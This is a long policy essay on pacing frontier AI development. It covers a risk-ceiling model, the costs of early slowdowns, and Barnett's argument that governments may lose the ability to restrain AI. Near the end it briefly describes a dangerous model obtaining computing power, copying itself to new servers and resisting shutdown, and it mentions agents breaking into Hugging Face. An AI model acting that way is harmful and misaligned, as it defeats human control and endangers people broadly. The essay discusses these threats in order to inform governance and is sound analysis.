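The first term in the brackets is state hazard and the second is step hazard. Each addition of about 0.69 to safety knowledge, S, halves both. Slowing down therefore helps in the model if the extra months add enough to S. If safety research produced no knowledge, a version of the AI Futures Project's minimum shares that used the whole year of delay would raise the risk of catastrophe 5.4 percentage points above the 75% at full speed. A restriction of the same overall strength on research models would raise it 16.8 points, because it adds time late in the takeoff, when each month is most dangerous.

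### How much safety research a ceiling demands

Gan's scenario starts when the Automated Coder arrives. A developer going at full speed uses half its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research and the rest to serve customers. Its computing power doubles every six months, and its models speed up their own improvement. Capability rises slowly for a year, then covers the upper half of its range in the last three months, which also contain three quarters of the danger. The hazard rises from 0.0047 a month at the start to 1.20 at the end. If the hazard stayed at 1.20 for a month, the risk of catastrophe would be about 70%.

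A regulator commits to two limits for this takeoff. The first caps risk at 4.92% a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% each. At full speed, the developer exceeds this cap after 13.1 months. The second limit is that no level of capability may be delayed by more than 12 months, since a rival might otherwise take the lead.

The model represents the rival only by this fixed number. A real rival could respond to an American slowdown by slowing down too, stealing more, or spending more on its own research. The AI Futures Project expects American pacing to slow China somewhat, since China would have less to copy, so the real deadline might depend on the policy.

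Gan also needs a figure for the productivity of safety research. No one has measured it, so Gan infers it from the AI Futures Project's guesses. For a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff to cut the risk from 75% to 40%, each month of safety research at the usual 5% share must remove 8.3% of all later hazard, which Gan calls the fitted productivity. This inference is debatable because the AI Futures Project attributed the fall to 40% to continuing risk assessment, which would slow companies most near the end, and not to an early pause. The 8.3% rests on one group's example and Gan's assumption about it, and the true figure could be several times higher or lower.

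Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Researchers would have to halve it about 5.8 times to bring it under the ceiling. If all computing power went to safety research, safety research would get 20 times its usual share, but Gan assumes strongly diminishing returns, so safety knowledge would grow only 2.74 times as fast. Each halving would then take 2.9 months, and getting under the ceiling would take at least 17.2 months.

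The developer has 30 months, the 18-month takeoff plus 12 months of permitted delay. If the productivity of safety research is below 17.2/30, or 0.57, of its fitted value, no schedule can stay within both the risk limit and the permitted delay. The true threshold is higher than 0.57, because this calculation leaves no computing power for developing the final model.

Gan doesn't calculate a latest starting date, but these figures imply one. At the fitted productivity, S grows by 0.086 a month at full speed and by 0.236 a month when everything goes into safety, and it has to reach 4.05 by month 30. Let a be the true productivity as a fraction of the fitted value, and suppose that the developer switches from full speed to pure safety research in month t. It then needs

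a·[0.086t + 0.236(30 − t)] ≥ 4.05

The switch must come within about eight and a half months of the Automated Coder if a is 0.7, and within about two months if a is 0.6. At the fitted productivity, a later start would still leave enough time to learn, but the developer would already have exceeded the ceiling in month 13. These are the latest possible dates, and a real schedule would need to start sooner. The weaker safety research is, the earlier the slowdown must begin, and a government that can't tell how weak that research is must plan for the worst value it can't rule out.

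### Learning first and replaying later

Gan's way of keeping both promises is to "learn, then replay". When the Automated Coder arrives, the developer stops all capability research for a year and works only on safety. It then follows the development path it would have taken at full speed, exactly 12 months late.

This works because computing power keeps growing during the wait. After a year the developer has four times as much, so an eighth of its computing power now does the work that half would have done a year earlier. In general, if computing power K grows at rate G and full-speed development takes the share x₀, a developer that starts τ months late needs only the share x₀·e^(−Gτ):

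x₀·e^(−Gτ)·K(τ + u) = x₀·K(u)

Here u is the number of months since development began. The left-hand side is the late developer's research power, and the right-hand side is that of the developer that never waited, at the same stage. With 12.5% of its computing power, the late developer reaches every level of capability a year after the other developer, and it can use the remaining 87.5% for safety throughout.

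In the scenario, this plan meets both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as the fitted value. This threshold is above 0.57 mainly because the final model also carries step hazard. At that pace, its step hazard is as large as its state hazard, so the plan requires one more halving. Nobody knows whether another plan would succeed between 0.57 and 0.69.

The plan leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe if the productivity of safety research is 0.69, and a 2% risk at the fitted productivity. Gan compares the 8% with a 75% risk at full speed, but the 75% was calculated at the fitted productivity. The risk at full speed would be higher if safety research were less productive.

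Customers pay for this. With all spare computing power going to safety, they receive nothing until month 30. Gan compares cheaper versions:

| Version of the plan | Lowest productivity that keeps the ceiling | Catastrophe risk at the fitted productivity | Value lost to customers over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months of learning, then all spare computing power to safety | 0.69 | 2% | 13% |
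| 12 months of learning, then the usual 5% to safety | 1.08 | 9% | 4.7% |
| 7.5 months of learning, then 40% to safety | 1.00 | 8% | 4.1% |

The five-year losses look small because customers get most of the value in the later years, when the models are better and computing power is far greater. Over the first two years, customers lose about half the value they would have had, even under the versions with smaller losses.

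In the model, computing power doubles every six months whatever the developer does. In reality, customers and investors pay for it, and a company with no customers for two and a half years would probably struggle to keep buying chips at that rate. The AI Futures Project reserved 70% for customers partly so that companies could keep earning. If computing power doubled only once a year, the replay would need a quarter of it instead of an eighth. That might do only modest damage to the plan, since diminishing returns make the last portion of safety computing the least valuable, but the company going bankrupt would be more serious.

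The plan is more sensitive to another assumption in Gan's main scenario, that everything researchers learn from the takeoff's weakest model during the learning year still protects people from the strongest. If half of that knowledge stops applying along the way, the required productivity rises from 0.69 to 1.07, above the fitted value. Amodei and Bostrom also disagree about whether results on today's models carry over to later ones, and here the answer determines whether a regulator can promise to keep risk under the limit.

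### When a pause may begin

An extra month of safety research early in the takeoff reduces the risk in every later month, and it adds little risk itself because the existing model is still fairly safe. Gan puts the value of the month at mA − w, where m is the knowledge it adds, A is the total hazard still to come and w is the state hazard of the model that stays in use. At the start this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, a saving of about 0.117 in total hazard. As the takeoff goes on, A shrinks and w grows, and the value falls below zero just before month 16. From then on, a pause that kept safety research at its usual share would add more hazard than it removed. If the paused company sent all its computing power to customers, the value would fall below zero a month earlier.

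Stronger models may teach researchers more, as Bostrom assumes when he advises saving the delay for later phases. Gan tests this with a 12-month pause in which the computing power for capability research moves to safety. If all knowledge carries over, it is best to start at once, whether productivity stays constant or triples over the takeoff. With constant productivity, this cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. If productivity stays constant but half the knowledge fades, the best start is month 2, but the risk is only 0.03 percentage points lower than with an immediate start. Waiting matters much only if productivity triples and half the knowledge fades. The best start is then month 9, which leaves a risk of 27%, compared with 30% for starting at once.

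So in this scenario, starting the pause too early adds at most about three points to the risk of catastrophe. If the takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18, the best start in the case most favourable to waiting is month 26, which lowers the risk by about six points compared with starting immediately. These differences are small compared with the reduction from pausing at all, but they leave out the other downsides of delay.

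A pause can lower the total risk and still break the monthly ceiling. Gan gives three tests that it must pass to keep both promises:

- The hazard has not exceeded the ceiling at any time before the pause starts.
- The model that stays in use during the pause has a state hazard no higher than the ceiling.
- The pause is long enough to keep every later hazard under the ceiling, and no longer than the lead over the rival.

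The first test counts against waiting for better research, because later safety research can't undo the months in which a developer ran more risk than the rule allowed, no matter how productive that research is.

No starting date meets the scenario's own ceiling of 0.0492. Development at full speed ends with a hazard about 24 times the ceiling. Even with constant productivity and no fading, an immediate pause would have to last 17.2 months to bring the hazard down to the ceiling, and the lead allows only 12. (The match with the earlier figure of 17.2 is a coincidence.) Learning first and replaying later succeeds only because heavy safety research continues after development resumes. A regulator could not achieve a limit this strict by stopping companies for a year and then letting them work as they did before.

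With looser ceilings some dates do pass. In the case most favourable to waiting, where productivity triples and half the knowledge fades, a 12-month pause gives these results:

| Ceiling per month | Starting dates that pass | Best of these | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0492 | None | None | Not applicable |
| 0.15 | Months 13.5 to 15.8 | Month 13.5 | 32% |
| 0.30 | Months 8.5 to 16.7 | Month 9.2 | 27% |
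| 0.50 | Months 0 to 17.2 | Month 9.2 | 27% |

At a ceiling of 0.15, a pause before month 13.5 produces too little lasting knowledge, and one after month 15.8 comes too late because the developer has already exceeded the ceiling. To pause within that window, a government would need to know how far the takeoff had progressed, to within a few weeks. A government seems unlikely to choose one of the looser ceilings, though, because they allow a hazard equivalent to a 14% to 39% chance of catastrophe in a single month.

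### Whether anyone could enforce a ceiling

Gan assumes that developers obey and that the regulator can see the hazard, but neither is true today. The AI Futures Project notes that the evaluation group METR publishes an outside assessment of several companies' risks, but without the numerical estimates a cap would need. To produce them, assessors would have to quantify the risk of an event that has never happened, for systems that change from month to month.

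If safety research is less productive than estimated, the government would soon be unable to stay under the risk ceiling and still meet the deadline. Gan simulates a simple controller that slows development just enough to stay under the ceiling. It delays development by 25 months if safety research is half as productive as the fitted value, and by 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. With delays that long, the government would have to drop the ceiling or give up the lead.

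Keeping the monthly hazard under the ceiling might not be safer than going at full speed. If research is a quarter as productive and the risk at full speed is still 75%, the slower path ends with a 95% risk because its lower hazard lasts so much longer. Even in the original scenario, 30 months at the ceiling would add up to a 77% risk, so the monthly limit alone doesn't guarantee a low total risk. Gan suggests that a budget for total hazard would limit the risk directly, although it would have to meet the same deadline.

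Many experts would reject the scenario's 75% full-speed risk. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10% for outcomes this bad. Rerunning the scenario with a full-speed risk of 25%, 10% or 5% leaves the required productivities at 0.57 and 0.69, but only because Gan tightens the ceiling in proportion, to 0.0018 a month at a 5% risk. Someone who believes the lower figures and accepts a ceiling of 0.0492 would need far less safety research, and could start the slowdown later or perhaps not at all.

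All of these dates count from the arrival of the Automated Coder, so the model can't be used to judge whether slowing down earlier is worthwhile. The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing would be good from roughly when the Automated Coder arrives. In August 2026 its members disagreed about starting aggressive pacing immediately. Some thought it clearly good on balance, and others thought it neutral or only slightly good. They all wanted the government to try a moderate version immediately, such as a minimum safety share of 5 to 20%, so that officials and auditors would know how to run a stricter one.

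They also worried that companies might reach more dangerous milestones before everyone agreed that this one had passed. Gan's arithmetic makes that worry more pressing. If safety research were 0.6 times as productive as the fitted value, a government would have about two months after the Automated Coder to move every developer's computing power into safety. It would need its assessors inside the companies before then.

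## The costs of starting too early

Slowing AI development too early could leave the world less safe than not slowing it at all. A government might use up time it will need later, let a more reckless developer take the lead, or raise an alarm that makes people ignore the next one. An early slowdown also delays whatever good AI would have done, which harms people who are ill or poor today but hardly affects humanity's chance of surviving.

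### Spending the lead too soon

Pacing development uses up a country's lead over its rivals. If American companies are six months ahead of China's and spend three of those months examining today's models, they will have only three left to examine the more dangerous models that come later. A government that believed the figures in Bostrom's phase model would save nearly all of its lead for the end.

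Each month of an American halt would probably shorten the lead over China by less than a month, though. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to close a lead of four to eight months. If so, China would advance at between a third and two thirds of the pre-halt American pace, and a three-month halt would shorten the lead by one to two months.

A lead saved for later can also disappear, since a spy could steal a model or a Chinese company could find a better training method. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the gap between American and Chinese models has varied between four and 14 months since 2023. The gap can also widen. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might end up as much as nine months behind, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation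 (training a model on a rival's answers).

If a saved month has a 30% chance of disappearing before anyone uses it, saving it makes sense only if it would do at least 1.4 times as much good later as it would now. Bostrom's figures are well above that threshold. Gan's main scenario falls below it, because an early month is worth more than a late one.

### Work that moves to less careful developers

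The objection American officials raise most often is that China would carry on. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead.

Bessent's argument is about national power, and it bears on existential risk only if the developer that takes the lead is less careful or would do something worse with the technology. If both countries' developers were equally likely to lose control of a superintelligent system, losing the lead would harm America greatly but barely change the risk of extinction. Amodei does think it matters who builds AI first, and his November essay gives the need to keep authoritarian states from doing so as a reason not to stop.

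Work can also move between companies in the same country. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, told Anthropic and OpenAI in September to go ahead and slow down, since they are the frontier. But Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks refused to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". Without a waiver or a law, Google, Meta and xAI would be free to overtake both companies. A legal limit on every American developer would prevent that, though work could still move abroad.

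American limits on stem cell research offer some evidence of how much research moves abroad when one country restricts it. In August 2001 President Bush restricted federal money for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) estimates that American output in the field fell 35 to 40% below what it would otherwise have been. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003. Output then recovered, largely through elite American universities and researchers with partners abroad, so the limit set American research back, but not permanently. Frontier AI development may be harder to move than a stem cell laboratory because it needs enormous numbers of advanced chips, which America restricts, but the commercial reward for moving it is far larger.

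### How far behind China is

Estimates of how far China trails the frontier range from "almost level" to most of a year. In April 2026 Bessent put the American lead at three to six months (Curtis, *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race*). The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, that month and placed it about eight months behind. Epoch AI estimates that China has trailed by an average of seven months since 2023. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have lately been Chinese, and Epoch AI (2026) found that open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January.

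Other reports make the gap sound small. Caixin Global (2026) puts it at 2.7%, citing Stanford University's annual AI Index, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run newspaper China Daily, puts it at about 3%. These figures don't contradict the others, because they measure a difference in test scores, not in time. A Chinese model can score 3% below the leader and still come out many months after an American model with the same score.

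Even estimates of the gap in months depend on the method. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, points out that developers release models in steps, so a Chinese model rarely matches an American one exactly. Suppose American models score 100 in January and 110 in September, and a Chinese model scores 105 in October. The gap is nine months if measured from the January model, which the Chinese model beats, and one month if measured from the September model, which it trails. The analyst prefers to draw a smooth line through the American scores, which reaches 105 in May and makes the gap five months.

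The gap between American and Chinese models also differs by skill. In July, a British and American study of hacking ability gave the Chinese model Kimi K3 a score of 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for top American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). By October, a newer Kimi was three points behind the best American model on a general ranking, and a DeepSeek model had come second on a cybersecurity test (Park, 2026, in the South Korean newspaper ETNews). The true gap could be larger, because these tests cover only released models and OpenAI, for one, has a stronger model that it has not released.

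This evidence seems to best support an American lead of roughly four to nine months. That would allow a short American slowdown, but probably not the 12 months in Gan's scenario, unless China slows too. An agreement to slow down together would have to cover many firms. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American champions and dozens of strong Chinese developers, so Beijing would have to watch far more companies than Washington would.

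Bessent has given a reason to negotiate soon. In May he told CNBC that America and China could hold "wholesome discussions" on AI because America was ahead, and that they would not be having the same talks if China led (Awesome Capital, *Bessent*, 2026). If he is right, America's bargaining position is strongest while its lead lasts. Amodei argued in his September essay that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice any of the American lead. He would seek an agreement with China while keeping the export controls, and he later praised the White House for setting up a hotline with Beijing to report AI incidents. The hotline gives each side some warning but no way to check how fast the other is training.

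### Chips and ideas that pile up

A slowdown may only postpone progress and then release it all at once. Suppose a government forbids training runs above a certain size for two years while companies keep buying chips. If their computing power doubles every six months, as in Gan's scenario, each company ends the two years with 16 times the computing power it started with. When the government lifts the limit, each company could skip several generations of models and train a far more capable one. Researchers call this stored potential an overhang, and *AI pause will likely backfire* used it in 2023 as an argument against a pause.

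The jump is dangerous because it skips intermediate models that developers would have built without the limit. Everyone could have learned from those models' failures. The jump also squeezes the same advance into less time, which can make the steps more dangerous in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958 without a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed on 1 September 1961 and carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest man-made explosion ever. The United States resumed within two weeks. Soviet designers had kept working during the pause, and no inspectors were in place to notice the preparations. The three countries still signed a treaty in 1963 banning tests in the air, under water and in space.

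For AI, the argument is weaker than it first appears. A pause doesn't create chips, so the jump when it ends should carry developers roughly to where they would have been anyway, and probably not as far. Ideas about training need experiments at scale, which the limit would prevent, and companies that can't train larger models may buy fewer chips. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, writing for investors, expects that a cap on computing power would directly reduce demand for chips. A government can also lift the limit gradually, as in Gan's plan to learn first and replay later, but it may end an unpopular pause in a hurry.

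Amodei now prefers to block models that reach a dangerous level of capability without matching safeguards, instead of capping the computing power that companies use for research. Such a rule has no single end date on which every company would suddenly advance. But it doesn't directly slow chip buying, so a company that satisfied the regulator after a delay might have a large stock of chips ready to use.

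### Warnings that people stop believing

If a government slows AI because of a danger that doesn't appear, people may ignore its next warning. Suppose the public thinks there is a 50% chance that the government's experts can recognise a dangerous AI system. Experts who can would raise a false alarm in 10% of harmless cases, and experts who can't would in 50%. After one false alarm, Bayes' rule lowers the public's confidence in the experts from 50% to 17%. If good experts had explained beforehand that they would act early and raise false alarms in 30% of harmless cases, confidence would fall only to 38%.

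About three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, so researchers can use them to study whether false alarms make people respond less to warnings in real emergencies. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that a tornado's expected death toll was 12 to 29% higher in areas where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher. But *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), a survey of over 4,000 people in the south-eastern states, found that a county's false alarm rate did not predict whether people took shelter. Residents generally believed the warnings were more accurate than they were. False alarms may therefore make people respond less, but they don't always do so.

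A false alarm over a new technology or disease is rarer and more public than most. After a swine flu outbreak at an army base in 1976, the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a pandemic that never came. It stopped the vaccinations after doctors linked the vaccine to a rare paralysing illness, and the head of the Centers for Disease Control lost his job. Officials who remember this have a personal reason to wait for better evidence next time.

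Biologists had a better experience in 1974, when leading researchers asked their colleagues to hold off on certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because nobody knew how dangerous they were. Scientists largely complied. After a conference at Asilomar in 1975, safety rules replaced the moratorium, and the authorities relaxed the rules within a few years as the feared accidents didn't happen. The pause didn't stop the field, and by 1978 researchers had made human insulin in bacteria. This pause was easier to organise than an AI pause would be, because few laboratories did the work and most depended on public money.

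AI had a smaller alarm in February 2019, when OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 for fear of misuse, though the model would seem very weak today. OpenAI released it that November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. Sceptics still bring up GPT-2 when a company calls a new model too dangerous to release. They can make a similar argument about the 2023 open letter that called for a pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4, since developers soon trained such models and no catastrophe followed.

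In 2026 this distrust was already strong in Washington, although the government had not imposed a slowdown. "I think this is becoming a panic," Sacks said in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026). *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reported that when the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in protest at the race to superintelligence, Sacks suggested that someone had orchestrated the resignation. By October, Washington was losing patience with AI executives and beginning to see them as a political liability, according to *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026). So companies can lose credibility by talking about danger, whether or not a government acts on it. A government that slowed AI on their word would share their credibility problem, so it would do better to rely on published criteria and its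 own tests.

An early slowdown that worked might also look like a false alarm, because the catastrophe would not happen. The government could defend its decision only if it had recorded beforehand what it feared and what it expected researchers to learn.

### Rules that suit large companies

Sacks accused Amodei's November plan of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that he called audits and similar duties "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and said they wouldn't work for the many small custom models that businesses use. A company with billions in revenue could easily pay for a hypothetical $5 million audit, but having to pay for one would bankrupt a start-up with $4 million in the bank.

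Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, thinks the word "capture" is too kind, because the big companies created the rules and so have no need to capture them. Karpf also notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell its shares to the public when Amodei proposed the slowdown. These facts give Anthropic a motive, though a company can profit from a rule that the public also needs. The industry doesn't always want more regulation, either. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in states including Massachusetts.

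Exempting small developers would answer most of Sacks's complaint. The FRONTIER Act's duties would fall on only the largest companies, and few start-ups can afford to train a frontier model. VandeHei and Allen mention a different reply, that small models can also be dangerous, especially when anyone can download them and remove the safeguards. This may well be right, but it helps Sacks's case, because rules covering those models would fall on the small firms he has in mind.

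Entrenching a few large companies could even make a slowdown easier to enforce, since inspectors would have fewer places to visit. The greater threat to safety is that the companies shape a rule too weak to stop them, and officials then believe they have dealt with the problem. This is more likely early on, when the companies have almost all the expertise. Sacks also questions the independence of METR, the evaluation group. If a public agency chose and paid the evaluators, they would be less open to that suspicion.

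Sacks would rather rely on market pressure and product liability, which makes companies pay for harm their products cause. The European Union will apply strict liability to software from 9 December 2026. Liability can make a company more careful about harms it could afford to pay for, but it protects much less against a catastrophe that would cost far more than the company is worth or leave nobody to sue. Amodei wants both rules and liability, and would not exempt companies from liability for following the rules.

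### The benefits people would wait for

Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If slowing AI by a year postponed every such cure by a year, tens of millions of people could die waiting. Bostrom argues for a fairly early launch because of such deaths.

If future generations count, the harm from delay matters less relative to existential risk. In 2003 Bostrom estimated that, for someone who values all future lives equally, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. He reasoned that civilisation could last for billions of years, so the delay would use up less than 1% of its future. On that view, a year's delay matters mainly if it changes the chance of survival. Someone who counts only people alive now must weigh the harm they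 would suffer from slower cures against their risk of dying in an AI catastrophe.

Growth and medicine also justify different amounts of risk. Bostrom cites a 2024 model by the economist Charles Jones, in which a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer, and if it does so quickly, growth alone justifies little risk. The planner accepts much more risk if the AI also lengthens lives. Delayed medicine is therefore a better argument against slowing down than delayed growth.

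### When institutions set the pace

Slowing AI development by a year may delay its benefits by less than a year. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to transform society and its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think how fast people and organisations change will limit its effects more than the capabilities will. Narayanan and Kapoor presented an earlier version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet.

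AI may find new drugs faster, but clinical trials would still take years. If promising drugs are already waiting for trials, a drug that AI discovers six months later because of a slowdown may spend less time in the queue and reach patients on the same day it would have otherwise. Reforming the trials could then save more lives than developing models faster would. During a slowdown at the frontier, hospitals and businesses could still adopt existing models, which many have barely begun to do.

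This reduces the downsides of pacing, but Kapoor and colleagues also give reasons to expect less from it. They think that highly capable models will remain widely available and that society needs many defences, of which alignment is only one. They consider resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but object when preserving the status quo becomes a goal in itself, as they think it has in the resistance to self-driving cars. This suggests that a government should pair any slowdown with specific work, such as securing software or reforming institutions, and not count the delay itself as a success.

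They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but see a growing gap between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that frontier agents produced. They plan to repeat the tests regularly for early warning, an approach that fits better with preparing now than with slowing development now.

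However, the obstacles that slow AI's benefits may not slow its dangers. A new drug needs a regulator's approval and a doctor willing to prescribe it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face needed neither, and an AI company can put a new model to work on its own research the day training ends. Institutional delay is a good reason to think pacing would harm patients less than Amodei's hopes imply, but it gives us little reason to think a loss of control would arrive slowly.

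### Preparing early costs much less

Most of these costs come from slowing development, not from preparing to slow it. Training inspectors doesn't reduce the lead over China, build up a stock of idle chips, or delay new drugs. If the danger never appears, the government will have wasted some salaries and a little of the companies' time, and few people will remember the preparation as a false alarm. Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators while staying at the frontier.

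A mild restriction, of the kind the AI Futures Project wants as practice, would do fairly little harm. If a company's computing power doubles every six months, giving up 5% of it sets the company back about two weeks. Giving up 20% sets it back about two months, which is a serious part of a lead of four to nine months. Anthropic recently delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks, according to VandeHei and Allen. Lifland's estimates suggest that a delay like that brings little harm or benefit.

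Preparation also has some costs. Sacks's point about fixed costs applies to audits and paperwork as much as to a slowdown, which is a reason to begin with the largest companies. Evaluators with access to a company's secrets could leak them to a rival. And once an agency has the power to block training, a government could use it too soon, or against a company it dislikes. Amodei asks for a defined administrative process to guard against arbitrary decisions, and a legislature could make the power expire unless lawmakers renewed it.

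## How waiting can remove the ability to act

A government that waits for better evidence assumes it will still be able to slow AI development when the evidence arrives. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that it may not be able to. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers have drafted an international agreement to halt frontier AI. His paper is about the narrower question of whether the major governments could still impose strong enough limits if they one day decided that the danger was unacceptable. Barnett lists 15 developments that would make this harder or impossible, and rates how difficult each would be to undo.

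### What restraint would require

Under the form of restraint Barnett describes, governments forbid any training run that uses more than a set amount of computing. To enforce the limit, they gather all large groups of AI chips into data centres that inspectors can monitor, and they track new chips from the factory to make sure none go elsewhere. They also restrict research that would let people train powerful models with less computing, or with chips scattered across many small sites. Each state lets its rivals check that it is doing all this. People can keep using existing models.

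A government that only wanted to slow development would need most of the same machinery, because it would still have to know who was training which models. Rules that rely on liability or on companies' own reports need much less, but they give less assurance that everyone is complying.

It is far easier to restrict the training of a frontier model than its use. Training one may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, and very few places have that many. Once the model exists, a few chips can run it. Inspectors could plausibly watch every large data centre in the world, but not every office with a rack of chips.

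Deleting a dangerous model wouldn't solve this. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Developers also make many copies during training, because they run the model on many chips at once and save its state as they go. A company that erased every copy could not prove it to a foreign government, and the company would be in the best position to keep one secretly. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

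The limit therefore has to stop dangerous models before anyone trains them. Barnett defines "catastrophically dangerous" broadly, to include models that could cause mass harm directly, models that could substantially help build such a model, and models that someone could modify to do either. A system very good at AI research would count even if it otherwise seemed harmless.

### What governments could undo

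The 15 developments fall into four groups:

| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Someone defeats the monitoring of chips | Governments lose track of existing chips; governments lose track of new chip production | None |
| Training thresholds | None | Developers learn to train across many small sites; limits on research fail | Training methods keep improving; a new kind of AI needs far less computing, or models gain dangerous abilities by running for longer |
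| Dangerous models | None | None | Someone trains one; someone releases one or steals it; someone releases one that can survive without human help |
| Politics | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspection; nobody is willing to enforce the rules | Society comes to depend on AI; power spreads to more countries, or America and China go to war | None |

The last column consists of knowledge and software, which people can copy but can't recall. The developments Barnett rates as reversible are mostly political, and a determined government could correct them, but they can still do permanent damage. If states refuse inspection for three years and then change their minds, the training methods that researchers published in those years will remain available. The ratings are Barnett's own judgements, and the paper isn't entirely consistent about them. The table rates losing track of chips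 as difficult to reverse, while the text says that widespread proliferation might be effectively irreversible.

AI hardware is fairly easy to track today because relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power, and a handful of factories make nearly all the best chips. But the number of missing chips matters more than their share of the total. If the world had ten million such chips, losing track of 1% would leave 100,000 unaccounted for, enough for a frontier training run. Smugglers already move chips without records, and states that expect a ban might hide some in advance or refuse to open their military data centres to inspectors.

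Better methods are a harder problem because they weaken the limit even if inspectors find every chip. By different estimates, the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If training runs stay the same length, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need ten after about eight years at the slowest rate, or after a little over two years at the fastest.

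Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose that governments build a "pause button" before they need it. It would combine chip registers and export controls with hardware that blocks training above a set amount of computing. An expert panel would lower the limit whenever a new model matched an older one's performance with less computing. That would keep the rule current for a while, but each cut would bring smaller clusters under inspection. If one consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model, no limit on computing would be practical. Al Ramiah and colleagues also accept that some of their mechanisms, particularly the changes to hardware, aren't ready to use.

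This is why Barnett thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months would have to cover research as well. Inspectors could keep track of leading researchers and interview them about their work. So few people can advance the frontier that a government might struggle to recruit them for a secret project without anyone noticing. However, these methods depend on people doing the research, and interviews would reveal much less if AI systems could do it.

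The worst case is a dangerous model that can obtain computing power, copy itself to new servers and adapt when people try to shut it down. Barnett cites a report by the research organisation RAND that considers extreme responses, such as disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses or shutting down the internet. Even these might fail, since some data centres are shielded against such pulses.

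Political support can also disappear gradually. The more armies, hospitals and businesses depend on AI, the more a restriction appears to threaten them. This is one reason to let people keep using existing models. Investors are already putting large sums into data centres on the assumption that progress will continue. America and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under arms control treaties despite deep distrust, which gives some grounds for hope.

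### Acting before clear evidence

Barnett's central argument is that governments can't see these points of no return coming. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, what a model will be able to do before someone trains it, or how to tell whether a system could drive its own improvement. A government might learn that it had passed such a point only afterwards. Barnett concludes that governments should act early to protect their options, because clear signals may come too late. The paper recommends five kinds of measure:

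- **Track AI chips.** Governments would locate existing stocks, act against smuggling, and require new chips to confirm their location in order to work. They would encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning chips.
- **Keep chip production concentrated.** Export controls would keep chip-making equipment out of countries unlikely to accept inspection later.
- **Develop ways to monitor chips.** Inspectors need to be able to tell training from ordinary use, with equipment that a hostile state can't fool.
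- **Track what models can do.** Companies would report capabilities, incidents and chip stocks, and the law would protect whistleblowers. Governments could add audits, or resident inspectors like those at American nuclear plants.
- **Talk to rivals.** America and China could begin by exchanging the locations of major data centres and news of their progress.

None of these would halt or slow development. Barnett describes their costs as relatively small, though chipmakers would lose some direct sales and foreign buyers might distrust a chip that reports its location. A government could adopt all five while still undecided about whether AI is dangerous.

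Tracking capabilities can help governments even if no reliable sign precedes a point of no return, as long as the signs they do see are informative, if imprecise. A test may show that this year's model is much better at research than last year's without showing whether next year's will be good enough to build its own successors. A government can't use such evidence to determine exactly when to act, but it can use it to justify leaving a wider margin.

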